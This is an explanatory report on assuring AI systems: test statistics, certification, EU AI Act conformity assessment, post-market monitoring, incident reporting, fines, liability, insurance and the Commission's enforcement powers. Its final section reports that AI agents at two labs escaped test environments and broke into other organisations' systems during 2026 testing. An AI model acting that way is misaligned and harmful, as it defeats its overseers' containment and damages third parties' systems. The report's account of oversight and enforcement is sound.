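Repeated testing gives a bad system more chances to pass. A summariser with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of summarising 3,000 notes without a failure. If a firm tests ten such versions on fresh notes and reports only the best result, it has a 40 per cent chance of reporting a clean run. Some of this happens without intent to cheat. When Levy and Katz's test fails to produce a normal distribution, for example, they suggest trying a larger sample or different inputs, and Levy and Perl suggest redefining the range of inputs. A firm should set its test plan in advance and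 report every run. After fixing a fault, it should also test on new cases, because passing the old ones may only show that the firm fixed those cases.

Contaminated tests contain questions that the model saw in training. If a third of the 3,000 notes were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and the remaining 2,000 support a limit of only about 1 in 670. To reduce this danger, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) published only 112 of its 544 benchmark questions.

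#### Averages that hide inconsistency

The questions in that benchmark, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, are meant to be easy for people. They come in 136 groups of four similar questions. Eighteen models answered each question six times, and Kelly and colleagues used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times.

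| Model | Correct on one attempt | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first and last models are 6.6 points apart on single attempts but 29.4 points apart on consistency. A buyer who saw only the single-attempt scores might think the two models were nearly interchangeable.

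An average also does not show whether a model fails at random or always on the same questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. For GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly all the failures were of the first kind. If a hospital's summariser omits 1 per cent of allergies at random, running it twice and comparing the results will catch most of the omissions. But if it always omits allergies to one drug because doctors abbreviate the name, a second run will omit them too, and every patient with that allergy is at risk.

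Using a different model as a checker helps less when both models fail on the same questions, which often happens. In one group of 18 models, 15 failed the same question. Two models that are each wrong in 1 of every 100 cases will both be wrong in 1 of every 10,000 if their errors are independent, but in 1 of every 200 if they share half their errors.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had made at least one model fail, so these scores are not estimates of how often the models fail in ordinary use. Individual people working without tools answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8 per cent of the time, but nobody measured how consistent they were, so the scores are not evidence that people are more reliable either.

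Very strict limits also require very accurate marking. An AI model marked the answers, and a later check found that about 0.3 per cent of all answers may have been marked as wrong when they were right or at least defensible. Errors at that rate hardly affect a comparison between 98 and 91 per cent, but 30 marking errors in 10,000 answers would make it impossible to tell whether a system stays below a limit of 1 in 10,000.

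## Certifying a system and checking the certifier

Most hospitals could not repeat the thousands of trials behind a summariser's test results, so they rely on somebody else to examine the evidence and usually see only a certificate or a short report. The value of that document depends on what the examiner looked at and on who chose and paid them.

### What a certificate covers

| What the auditor examines | Example | What remains unknown |
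|---|---|---|
| An organisation's processes | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether any particular system works well |
| A product | EU certificate for a face-recognition system | Whether buyers use it as intended |
| A single use | Safety case for a summariser in one hospital | Whether it would work in another hospital |
| An auditor's competence | Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 | Whether a particular audit was thorough |

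ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers an organisation's processes. To be certified, a firm must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and effects on people, audit its own work and correct the faults it finds. An outside auditor normally repeats the full check every three years and makes a shorter visit in each of the years between. The standard sets no maximum error rate, and the firm chooses which of its activities the certificate covers.

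Suppose the discharge summariser omits one drug allergy in 50, and the firm's own criterion allows one in 20. An auditor could properly certify the firm if it ran its tests, recorded the results and held its reviews as its procedures require. The certificate has some value, since a firm with no routine for handling complaints will probably be slow to notice a fault. But a hospital needs evidence about the summariser, and the certificate only covers how the firm works.

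The European standard on quality management, EN 18286, has the same limitation, though it is closer to the law. Its October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, whereas the general standard ISO 9001 also counts customers' expectations. Under the draft's definitions, an audit by an outside party on the firm's behalf is still an internal audit. A buyer who reads that a firm has had an "external" audit should therefore ask who the auditor was working for.

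A manufacturer can pass certification and still sell a bad product, as the French breast implant company PIP did. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system for years while the company filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before inspections it knew were coming. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants by the time French regulators stopped sales in 2010. EU law now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of such devices.

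### A safety case for the discharge summariser

A safety case covers one system in one use. In England, NHS standards already require the manufacturer of health software and the organisation that deploys it each to produce a clinical safety case. The example below is invented.

The firm's main claim is that, when condensing typed English notes about adult inpatients at one hospital, the summariser omits a recorded drug allergy from at most 1 in 1,000 of the summaries that should mention one. The firm supports this with five smaller claims.

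| Claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The summariser rarely omits an allergy | 1 omission in 5,000 test notes | The omitted drug had an abbreviated name |
| The test notes resemble real ones | Random sample of the hospital's notes from the past year | The hospital will change its record system in spring |
| The people marking the test notice omissions | Pharmacists found 97 of 100 omissions planted in summaries | 100 is a small sample |
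| The hospital uses the version tested | The model's supplier must give 30 days' notice of updates | The firm cannot inspect the model itself |
| Only suitable notes reach the summariser | A filter blocks scanned notes and children's notes | Nobody has tested the filter on files that mix typed and scanned pages |

One omission in 5,000 notes gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 in 1,050, which is just within the limit. That result applies to the hospital only if the test notes are typical and the pharmacists noticed the omissions, and only while the software and the notes stay the same. The firm does not count the doctor who signs each summary as a safeguard, because half the signatures in the logs come within ten seconds.

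A reviewer then tries to break the argument. Finding 97 of 100 planted omissions shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the pharmacists catch at least 92.4 per cent. At that rate the 5,000 notes are worth 4,620, and the upper bound rises to 1 in 975, which is over the limit. The firm plants another 300 omissions and the pharmacists find 293, or 390 of 400 in all. They therefore catch at least 95.8 per cent, and the bound falls to 1 in 1,010. (Combining two 95 per cent bounds leaves somewhat less than 95 per cent confidence in the result, so the reviewer may still ask for a larger test.)

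The reviewer also asks about the abbreviated drug name. About 1 in 100 of the notes that record an allergy use such an abbreviation, and in a fresh set of 200 such notes the summariser omits four allergies. This adds only 1 omission in 5,000 to the overall rate, so the average can still be within the limit. But a patient whose notes use an abbreviation faces an omission rate of 1 in 50, twenty times the limit. The firm adds a word search that copies any abbreviated allergy into the summary. Since the search can only add allergies, the earlier results still hold.

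After the firm tests the filter on mixed files, the reviewer accepts the case, but only for this hospital and this version of the model, and only until the record system changes. A test score alone would not have led anyone to set that time limit.

A safety case can become a formality if nobody seriously challenges it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because its writers had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. The independent adviser had approved the work without examining it properly. A firm that has already signed a contract to deliver a summariser could easily assume from the start that the summariser is safe.

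### Who checks a high-risk system in the EU

Conformity assessment is how a provider shows, before sale or use, that a system meets the law's requirements. Under the AI Act, some providers do this themselves, while others need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications in full |
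| The other seven areas in Annex III, including hiring, credit and public benefits | The provider |
| AI in products under listed safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

The software that screens benefit claims is in the middle row. Its provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. It then checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, including the duty in Article 9 to make residual risk acceptable, and confirms that the software's development and monitoring match the documentation. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system. The provider therefore sets the limit, tests the system and approves the result itself. An authority can demand the documentation later, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the software is used to stop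 a household's payments.

A notified body would read the documentation, could ask for the training and test data, and could run its own tests if the provider's were not convincing. Its certificates last up to four years for systems listed in Annex III and up to five for products. If the discharge summariser is a medical device in a class that needs outside approval, a notified body will have to examine it, so it may face more scrutiny than software that can leave a family without money for rent.

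Providers are trusted to assess their own systems for two reasons. Few outside bodies yet know how to assess AI, so requiring them for every hiring tool would create a long queue. A provider that signs a false declaration also risks a fine. But fines deter only if somebody finds the fault, and people can't easily tell when they have been wrongly rejected or delayed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amends the Act and confirms that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers check their own products by following harmonised standards, they may still do so, but only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements for the AI. This route no longer applies to AI in machinery, because the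 Commission will write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

The amendments also let existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices assess the AI inside those products, provided that authorities have checked the bodies' independence and competence. The bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Using existing bodies should shorten the queue, though expertise in pacemakers or lifts does not guarantee expertise in machine learning.

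### The new deadlines and the missing standards

The Act's duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

The EU adopted the change in European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is dated 8 July 2026, the date to cite. According to the official text, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council its decision on 29 June. The Council date matches EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The European Parliament's research service gives the adoption date as 29 May, but this cannot be right, because Parliament had not yet voted.

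The standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. That October they allowed the late drafts to skip the usual final vote, a step that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls "an exceptional and temporary measure". The first standard to follow was EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication later that month. It gained legal effect only on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it. No other standard for the Act seems to have reached that stage by early December, and Portail Qualité still lists those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as under development.

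This one standard supports Article 17, on quality management. The option to self-assess biometric systems, rather than use a notified body, depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk, data, accuracy and oversight. If the duties applied today, every provider of a high-risk face-recognition system would still need an assessment by a notified body.

#### For and against the delay

The Parliament and the Council justify the delay on the grounds that late standards and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance more expensive than expected. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and presented it as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. A firm that builds its procedures around a draft standard may have to rebuild them when the final text differs. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) examines how 23 European organisations,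 including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, were coping with unfinished standards.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone those demands without reducing them. The people these systems affect have the opposite complaint. If a faulty hiring program rejects a jobseeker in 2027, that person lacks protections that were due in August 2026, despite having done nothing to cause the delay.

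The rule for existing systems is harder to defend than the delay itself. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 may keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. Public authorities' systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply, so the benefit-screening software could run for almost four more years without an assessment. The rule also discourages improvement, because a provider that redesigns its tool to halve the number of wrongful rejections must then meet all the requirements that a rival avoids by leaving its faulty tool alone.

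Some delay was probably unavoidable, because a duty to prove compliance has little effect when neither the firm nor the inspector knows what would count as proof. The Commission first proposed linking the dates to the readiness of the standards, but the dates are now fixed. This protects the public from an open-ended wait, but firms could face the duties without the standards if the committee is late again.

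### Voluntary schemes

Several schemes from 2025 and 2026 offer assurance that the law does not yet require. They examine very different things.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Safety and security at companies that train leading models | Not settled; probably the companies |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision | The agent's vendor |
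| Singapore's assurance pilot and sandbox | A particular AI application in use | The state supports the programme; participants contribute their own work |

Miles Brundage and colleagues at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposed the four assurance levels in January 2026. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and depend largely on what the company shows them. At the highest, they check continuously and in enough depth to detect a company that is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

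The levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe a company is. A thorough audit could find terrible security that a shallow one might miss. Buyers and journalists could easily read "Level 3" as a better safety rating than "Level 1", so any published level should appear next to the audit's findings.

The AIUC-1 standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025. An outside auditor reviews the vendor's controls, and testers attack the agent to see whether it leaks data or takes harmful actions. Certificates last a year, with further tests every quarter. This process examines the product much more directly than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does.

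The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for AI agents. In principle this makes a certifier stricter, because lenient certificates lead to claims. Fire insurers in the United States supported safety tests of electrical goods for the same reason. But an insurer loses nothing from harms that don't lead to claims, such as when an agent wrongly rejects a thousand job applicants who never find out. Insurance therefore gives a certifier more reason to be strict about data leaks than about unfair decisions.

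In its 2025 pilot, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 testing firms. The firms tested whole applications in their real settings instead of running general tests on the underlying models, which suits limits that depend on use. The foundation has since opened a permanent sandbox for similar tests. The programme does not certify that an application is safe, so it is more useful for learning how to test than for deciding what to buy. A government agency set up the foundation, and its leading members include Google and Microsoft, which sell some of the technology that participants may want to test.

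A hospital buying a summariser would benefit most from a test like Singapore's, run on its own patient notes. None of these schemes specifies how many missed allergies the hospital should accept.

### When the auditor depends on the firm

An auditor paid by the firms it audits has a reason to please them. This problem, known as capture, can happen without bribery. An auditor may interpret a doubtful result in the firm's favor because it hopes to be hired again next year.

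The clearest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and their factories cut pollution.

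The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than the soundness of a safety argument. A second team could still rerun a summariser's tests on new notes, or repeat a sample of a hiring audit. New York's bias audits, where the employer picks the auditor, would be a natural place to try this.

#### Shopping for a lenient auditor

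Suppose a faulty system has a 30 per cent chance of passing any one audit. If its provider can try five auditors who judge independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. The provider then shows customers only a favourable report.

Competition between auditors can make this worse. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more local competitors passed more cars. Drivers who wanted a pass could go elsewhere, so strict garages risked losing customers.

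The AI Act partly prevents providers from shopping for a lenient certifier. A provider that applies to a notified body must declare that it has not made the same application to another, and notified bodies must tell one another about the certificates they refuse. These rules do not apply to voluntary audits, where a firm can withhold an unfavorable report. If every audit were listed in a public register before it began, outsiders could see when a report was missing. Medical researchers register trials in advance for a similar reason.

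Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission, rather than the provider, chooses the notified body for a small group of high-risk systems: those that need outside assessment and fall under the EU's AI Office. One example is a biometric system built by the company that trained the underlying model. The provider still pays for the assessment, and the Commission can remove an assessor that performs badly. Extending this arrangement to all notified bodies would be a sensible reform, but it would require enough assessors to choose from, and the Commission would have to avoid favouring the quickest.

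Other industries also limit how close auditors and their clients can become. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for auditing. After Enron collapsed, US law barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and made lead partners rotate every five years. Rotation brings in auditors who know less about the system. Few people have the skills to audit AI, so it may be better to rotate individuals than whole firms.

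#### Certificates that outlive the system

A certificate can become inaccurate long before it expires. A model updated monthly will go through 48 versions during a four-year certificate. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but the provider is usually the first to judge whether a change is substantial. A certificate should therefore identify the version and operating conditions it covers, and a public register should show whether it is still valid. Buyers need the register because a certification logo can stay on a website after the certificate lapses.

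Letting certificates expire on time is difficult if there are too few people to renew them. When the EU tightened its medical device rules, notified bodies could not reassess all the existing devices before the deadline. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 and revived some certificates that had already expired, partly to prevent shortages. AI regulators could likewise have to choose between withdrawing a system that hospitals depend on and trusting an assessment made before the software changed. A tested fallback, such as doctors writing the summaries themselves, would make it easier to let the certificate lapse.

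## Monitoring in use and enforcing the limit

A certificate describes a system as it was when it was tested. The discharge summariser passed on typed notes, with one version of the model and with pharmacists who were looking for mistakes. All three can change without anyone applying for a new certificate. Hospitals and regulators find out about such changes through post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing evidence about a system in use.

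### Why an approval goes out of date

Engineers call a loss of accuracy after launch "drift", and it often starts when the inputs change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis-warning program. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the program was raising false alerts.

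The model can also change while the inputs stay the same. If the developer of the summariser's underlying model replaces it with a newer one, summaries may improve on average but get worse for one unusual kind of note. Users also find new ways to use the summaries. Nurses might start relying on them when handing patients over between shifts, even though nobody has measured the errors in that use.

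People also stop checking the software's output. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists got 82 per cent right when the suggestion was correct, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. Under the harm formula from the first section, twice as many errors reach patients if the share that staff catch falls from 90 to 80 per cent, even though the software is no worse.

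Levy and Perl would require a new test whenever the provider materially updates a system or its operating conditions change, but a change that nobody notices would not trigger one.

### A monitoring plan

Suppose the hospital approved the summariser at an error rate of 1 per cent, counting any mistake that could affect a patient's treatment. (The stricter limit on missed allergies is separate.) The hospital's plan might look like this.

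| Question | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| What to log | Software version, type of note, the summary, the doctor's edits, the time taken to sign, and the total number of summaries |
| What to sample | 500 summaries a week, chosen at random, plus extra notes of kinds known to cause trouble |
| Who judges errors | Clinicians who do not work for the provider and did not sign the summary |
| What triggers a pause | One error that seriously injures a patient, or a confirmed rise in the error rate |
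| When to certify again | After a new model version, a new record system, a new group of patients, or any pause |

The sample has to be random. If reviewers look only at summaries that a doctor complained about, they will miss the errors that no doctor noticed, and they cannot calculate the error rate.

Reviewers can also become less attentive over time. If the true error rate doubles while the share of errors they notice halves, the reported rate will stay the same. The hospital can check for this by planting known errors in the sample every month, as the firm did for its safety case.

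A weekly sample is of little use for rare errors. If 100 of the 500 summaries should mention a drug allergy, a summariser exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 will omit an allergy about once every ten weeks, and a summariser with twice that error rate will do so about once every five weeks. It would take months to tell them apart. A better plan is to have a simple program compare every summary with the hospital's allergy list, so that pharmacists read only the mismatches.

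Some changes can be detected before they cause an error. Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that detects conditions outside the certified range, such as extreme weather, and switches the car to a safe manoeuvre. Similarly, the summariser's filter blocks scanned notes and leaves them for a doctor to summarise. Such monitors act immediately, but only on changes their designers anticipated.

### How long an alarm takes to sound

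At an error rate of 1 per cent, the reviewers should find five errors in 500 summaries on average, but chance will move the count up and down. The standard deviation, a measure of that movement, is

√(500 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 2.2.

A common rule is to sound an alarm at three standard deviations above the average. Here that is 11.7, so the alarm sounds at 12 errors. If nothing is wrong, it will sound about once in 190 weeks.

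If the true error rate doubles to 2 per cent, the average count rises to ten. That is still below the alarm threshold of 12, so the alarm sounds in only about 30 per cent of weeks. The average wait is 1 / 0.30, or a little over three weeks, and there is a 6 per cent chance that the alarm won't sound in the first eight weeks. The hospital produces about 2,100 summaries a week, so the doubled rate adds 21 flawed summaries a week, or about 70 on average before the alarm sounds.

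The hospital could read more summaries. It could also keep a running total, which statisticians call a cumulative sum. Each week it would add the number of errors minus seven, resetting the total to zero if the result was negative. The alarm would sound when the total reached six. Three consecutive weeks with 9, 10 and 8 errors would set it off (2 + 3 + 1 = 6), although each week is below 12. The table assumes that each summary takes ten minutes to review.

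| Weekly test | Reviewers' time a week | False alarms | Average wait if errors rise to 2% | Average wait if errors rise to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 summaries, alarm at 12 | 83 hours | Once in 190 weeks | 3.3 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 1,000 summaries, alarm at 20 | 167 hours | Once in 300 weeks | 1.9 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 2,000 summaries, alarm at 34 | 333 hours | Once in 390 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 4 weeks |
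| 500 summaries, running total | 83 hours | Once in 190 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 7 weeks |

The running total requires no extra reading and is much better at catching a small, lasting rise. It catches a sudden doubling less than a week sooner. Reading 2,000 summaries would catch a rise sooner still, but it means checking nearly everything the software writes, and that time might be better spent having doctors write the summaries.

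If switching the software off would delay discharges, the hospital shouldn't do so after a single alarm. It could instead read another 500 summaries immediately and pause the software if it finds eight or more errors. This check would confirm 78 per cent of real doublings and only 13 per cent of false alarms. It would miss about one real doubling in five, at least until the next alarm.

False alarms also increase with the number of tests. A hospital that ran 20 separate tests, for different wards and types of error, would get a false alarm about every ten weeks. But running too few tests hides local failures. If 100 hospitals pool their results and the error rate in one of them jumps to 20 per cent, the overall rate rises only to 1.19 per cent.

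How long a delay is tolerable also depends on scale. If the same fault appeared in all 100 hospitals, a delay of just over three weeks would mean about 7,000 extra flawed summaries, instead of 70 at one hospital. The provider can review a far larger sample than one hospital can, and has more reason to do so.

### Reporting serious incidents

Sampling estimates how often errors happen but will probably miss rare, severe ones, which incident reports cover. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the national authority. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) gives deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as providing early warning and holding providers accountable.

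The United States has no equivalent for AI in general, but it has long had one for medical devices, including those that use AI.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider | The manufacturer, and hospitals for deaths and serious injuries |
| Physical harm | Death or serious harm to health | Death or serious injury |
| Near misses | No | Yes, if the same malfunction could cause death or serious injury next time |
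| Breaches of fundamental rights | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline | 15 days, or less for the gravest incidents | 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed |

The American rule gives earlier warning, because an authority can learn of a fault before it hurts anyone. The European rule covers harms that the American one doesn't, such as unlawful discrimination by a hiring program, but a provider can report these harms only if somebody notices them.

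It is unclear whether anyone has to comply with Article 73 yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring and reporting duties as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But the European Parliament and Council's text of the amended Act postpones until August 2028 the rules that determine which of those systems count as high-risk. A duty on providers of high-risk systems has little effect while no system has that status. The Future of Privacy Forum's timeline (2026) also lists guidance on post-market monitoring that the Commission must publish.

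A separate duty does apply to the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance matters because a company will hesitate to file a report it expects to be used as evidence against it.

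#### What the reports leave out

Most incidents never reach an authority. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals reported fewer than 1 per cent of their device problems to the FDA. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent. AI errors may be harder to report than device problems or side effects, because a wrong summary looks much like a right one.

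Reports also lack a denominator, the number of times people used the product. Suppose regulators receive 20 reports about one summariser and five about another. If hospitals used the first product two million times and the second 100,000 times, the second has five times as many reports per use. If hospitals reported half of the first product's incidents and only a twentieth of the second's, the second's true incident rate is 50 times the first's.

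The FDA warns users of its device database that they cannot calculate rates from it, because problems are under-reported and the database doesn't show how often devices are used. An AI regulator could easily fix the lack of usage data. Providers of online software already count how often customers use it, often for billing, and could report those counts every quarter. Under-reporting is harder to fix, but random audits help because they can find errors that nobody reported.

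### Making a provider respond

Restricting a system's use is the fastest sanction. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked down. Within days Cruise stopped driverless rides across the country, and it then recalled 950 cars to change their software. Waymo likewise paused more rides than California required after losing access to the state's freeways. These are only two cases, but in both the company acted almost at once and went well beyond what the state had ordered.

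A recall obliges the maker to fix a product that people already have. Software makes this easier, since an update can reach nearly every car overnight, whereas owners of older cars often never bring them in for repair. But the update may not solve the problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million American cars to add stronger warnings to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Four months later, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after about 20 crashes involving cars that had received it. A regulator should therefore measure the error rate again after a recall, as it would for a new version.

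#### Fines

The evidence that fines work is fairly good, at least for pollution. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut violations in the same state by about two-thirds the following year. Most of the effect came from other mills, which had learned the regulator was serious about enforcement. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

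A small fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Lateness rose, apparently because parents treated the fine as the price of a service.

Whether a fine deters a provider depends on the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. Suppose a safeguard costs €2 million a year, and a provider that omits it has a 5 per cent chance of being fined each year. The fine would have to exceed €40 million to make the safeguard worthwhile on financial grounds alone. The AI Act caps fines for most breaches by a large company at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendments extend this rule to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps. A small mid-cap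 with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a fine of at most €3 million, which at a 5 per cent chance is an expected cost of at most €150,000 a year.

Raising the chance of detection would often deter violations more than raising the maximum fine. It would also be fairer, because very large fines with a small chance of detection punish a few unlucky firms for what many do. The threat of an order to stop selling the product may deter a small firm more than either.

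#### Liability

Liability makes a firm pay the people it has harmed. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) compared American states over nearly three decades and estimated that laws that reduced drivers' liability for accidents raised traffic deaths by about 6 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that people take more care when they expect to pay for harm, though a company's engineers may respond differently from drivers.

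EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data. It does not cover a wrongly denied job or a late benefit payment, so liability will be weakest for uses where victims already find errors hardest to notice.

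### Insurance, and insurers' retreat

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability, because an insured firm no longer pays for its own mistakes. Cohen and Dehejia found that wider car insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths. An insurer can counter this by watching its customers and charging careless ones more. Jin and Vasserman found that drivers became about 30 per cent safer while an American car insurer monitored them in exchange for a discount. An insurer that checked a provider's weekly error counts could have a similar effect.

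In 2025 many insurers began moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, drafted optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for several types of professional and management cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. A few specialist firms offered cover for AI risks instead. Armilla, for example, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI that performs worse than expected.

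Insurers continued to retreat from AI risk in 2026. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude it. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most customers had not checked their cover. Many other policies do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this omission could lead to disputes over claims, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions too.

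*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy changes to help build a working market for AI insurance, and argues that insurance can speed up the use of AI. The effect of insurers' retreat on safety is less clear. A large company without insurance pays for its own errors, which gives it more reason to prevent them. An uninsured start-up may go bankrupt after one bad accident, leaving the victims with nothing. It may also take less care beforehand, because it cannot lose more than it owns. A regulator could require insurance for uses that can injure people, but that works only if insurers are willing to sell it.

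### The Commission's powers over model providers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and in serious cases have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers if those fail.

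The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how this works.

- The Commission can ask for a model's source code and its weights (the numbers that training produces), and for as much access as the provider's own employees have.
- It can make the provider turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.
- When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the past 12 months.
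- If a risk of serious damage is urgent, it can block a model after an initial finding of a breach, before it opens proceedings for a fine.
- A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings.

The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendments give officials further powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and over some other systems under the AI Office. Officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. A daily penalty suits a continuing breach better than a single fine because the total grows until the company complies.

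These powers are strong and make inspection much easier than it is for most high-risk systems, but the Commission has no numerical risk limit to enforce. It can find that a provider assessed a risk badly or ignored it. However, because each provider chooses its own acceptance criteria, officials will have to argue about whether the process was good enough.

#### The first test

During testing in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information in October, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor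 the use of their models.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report from 4 December that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

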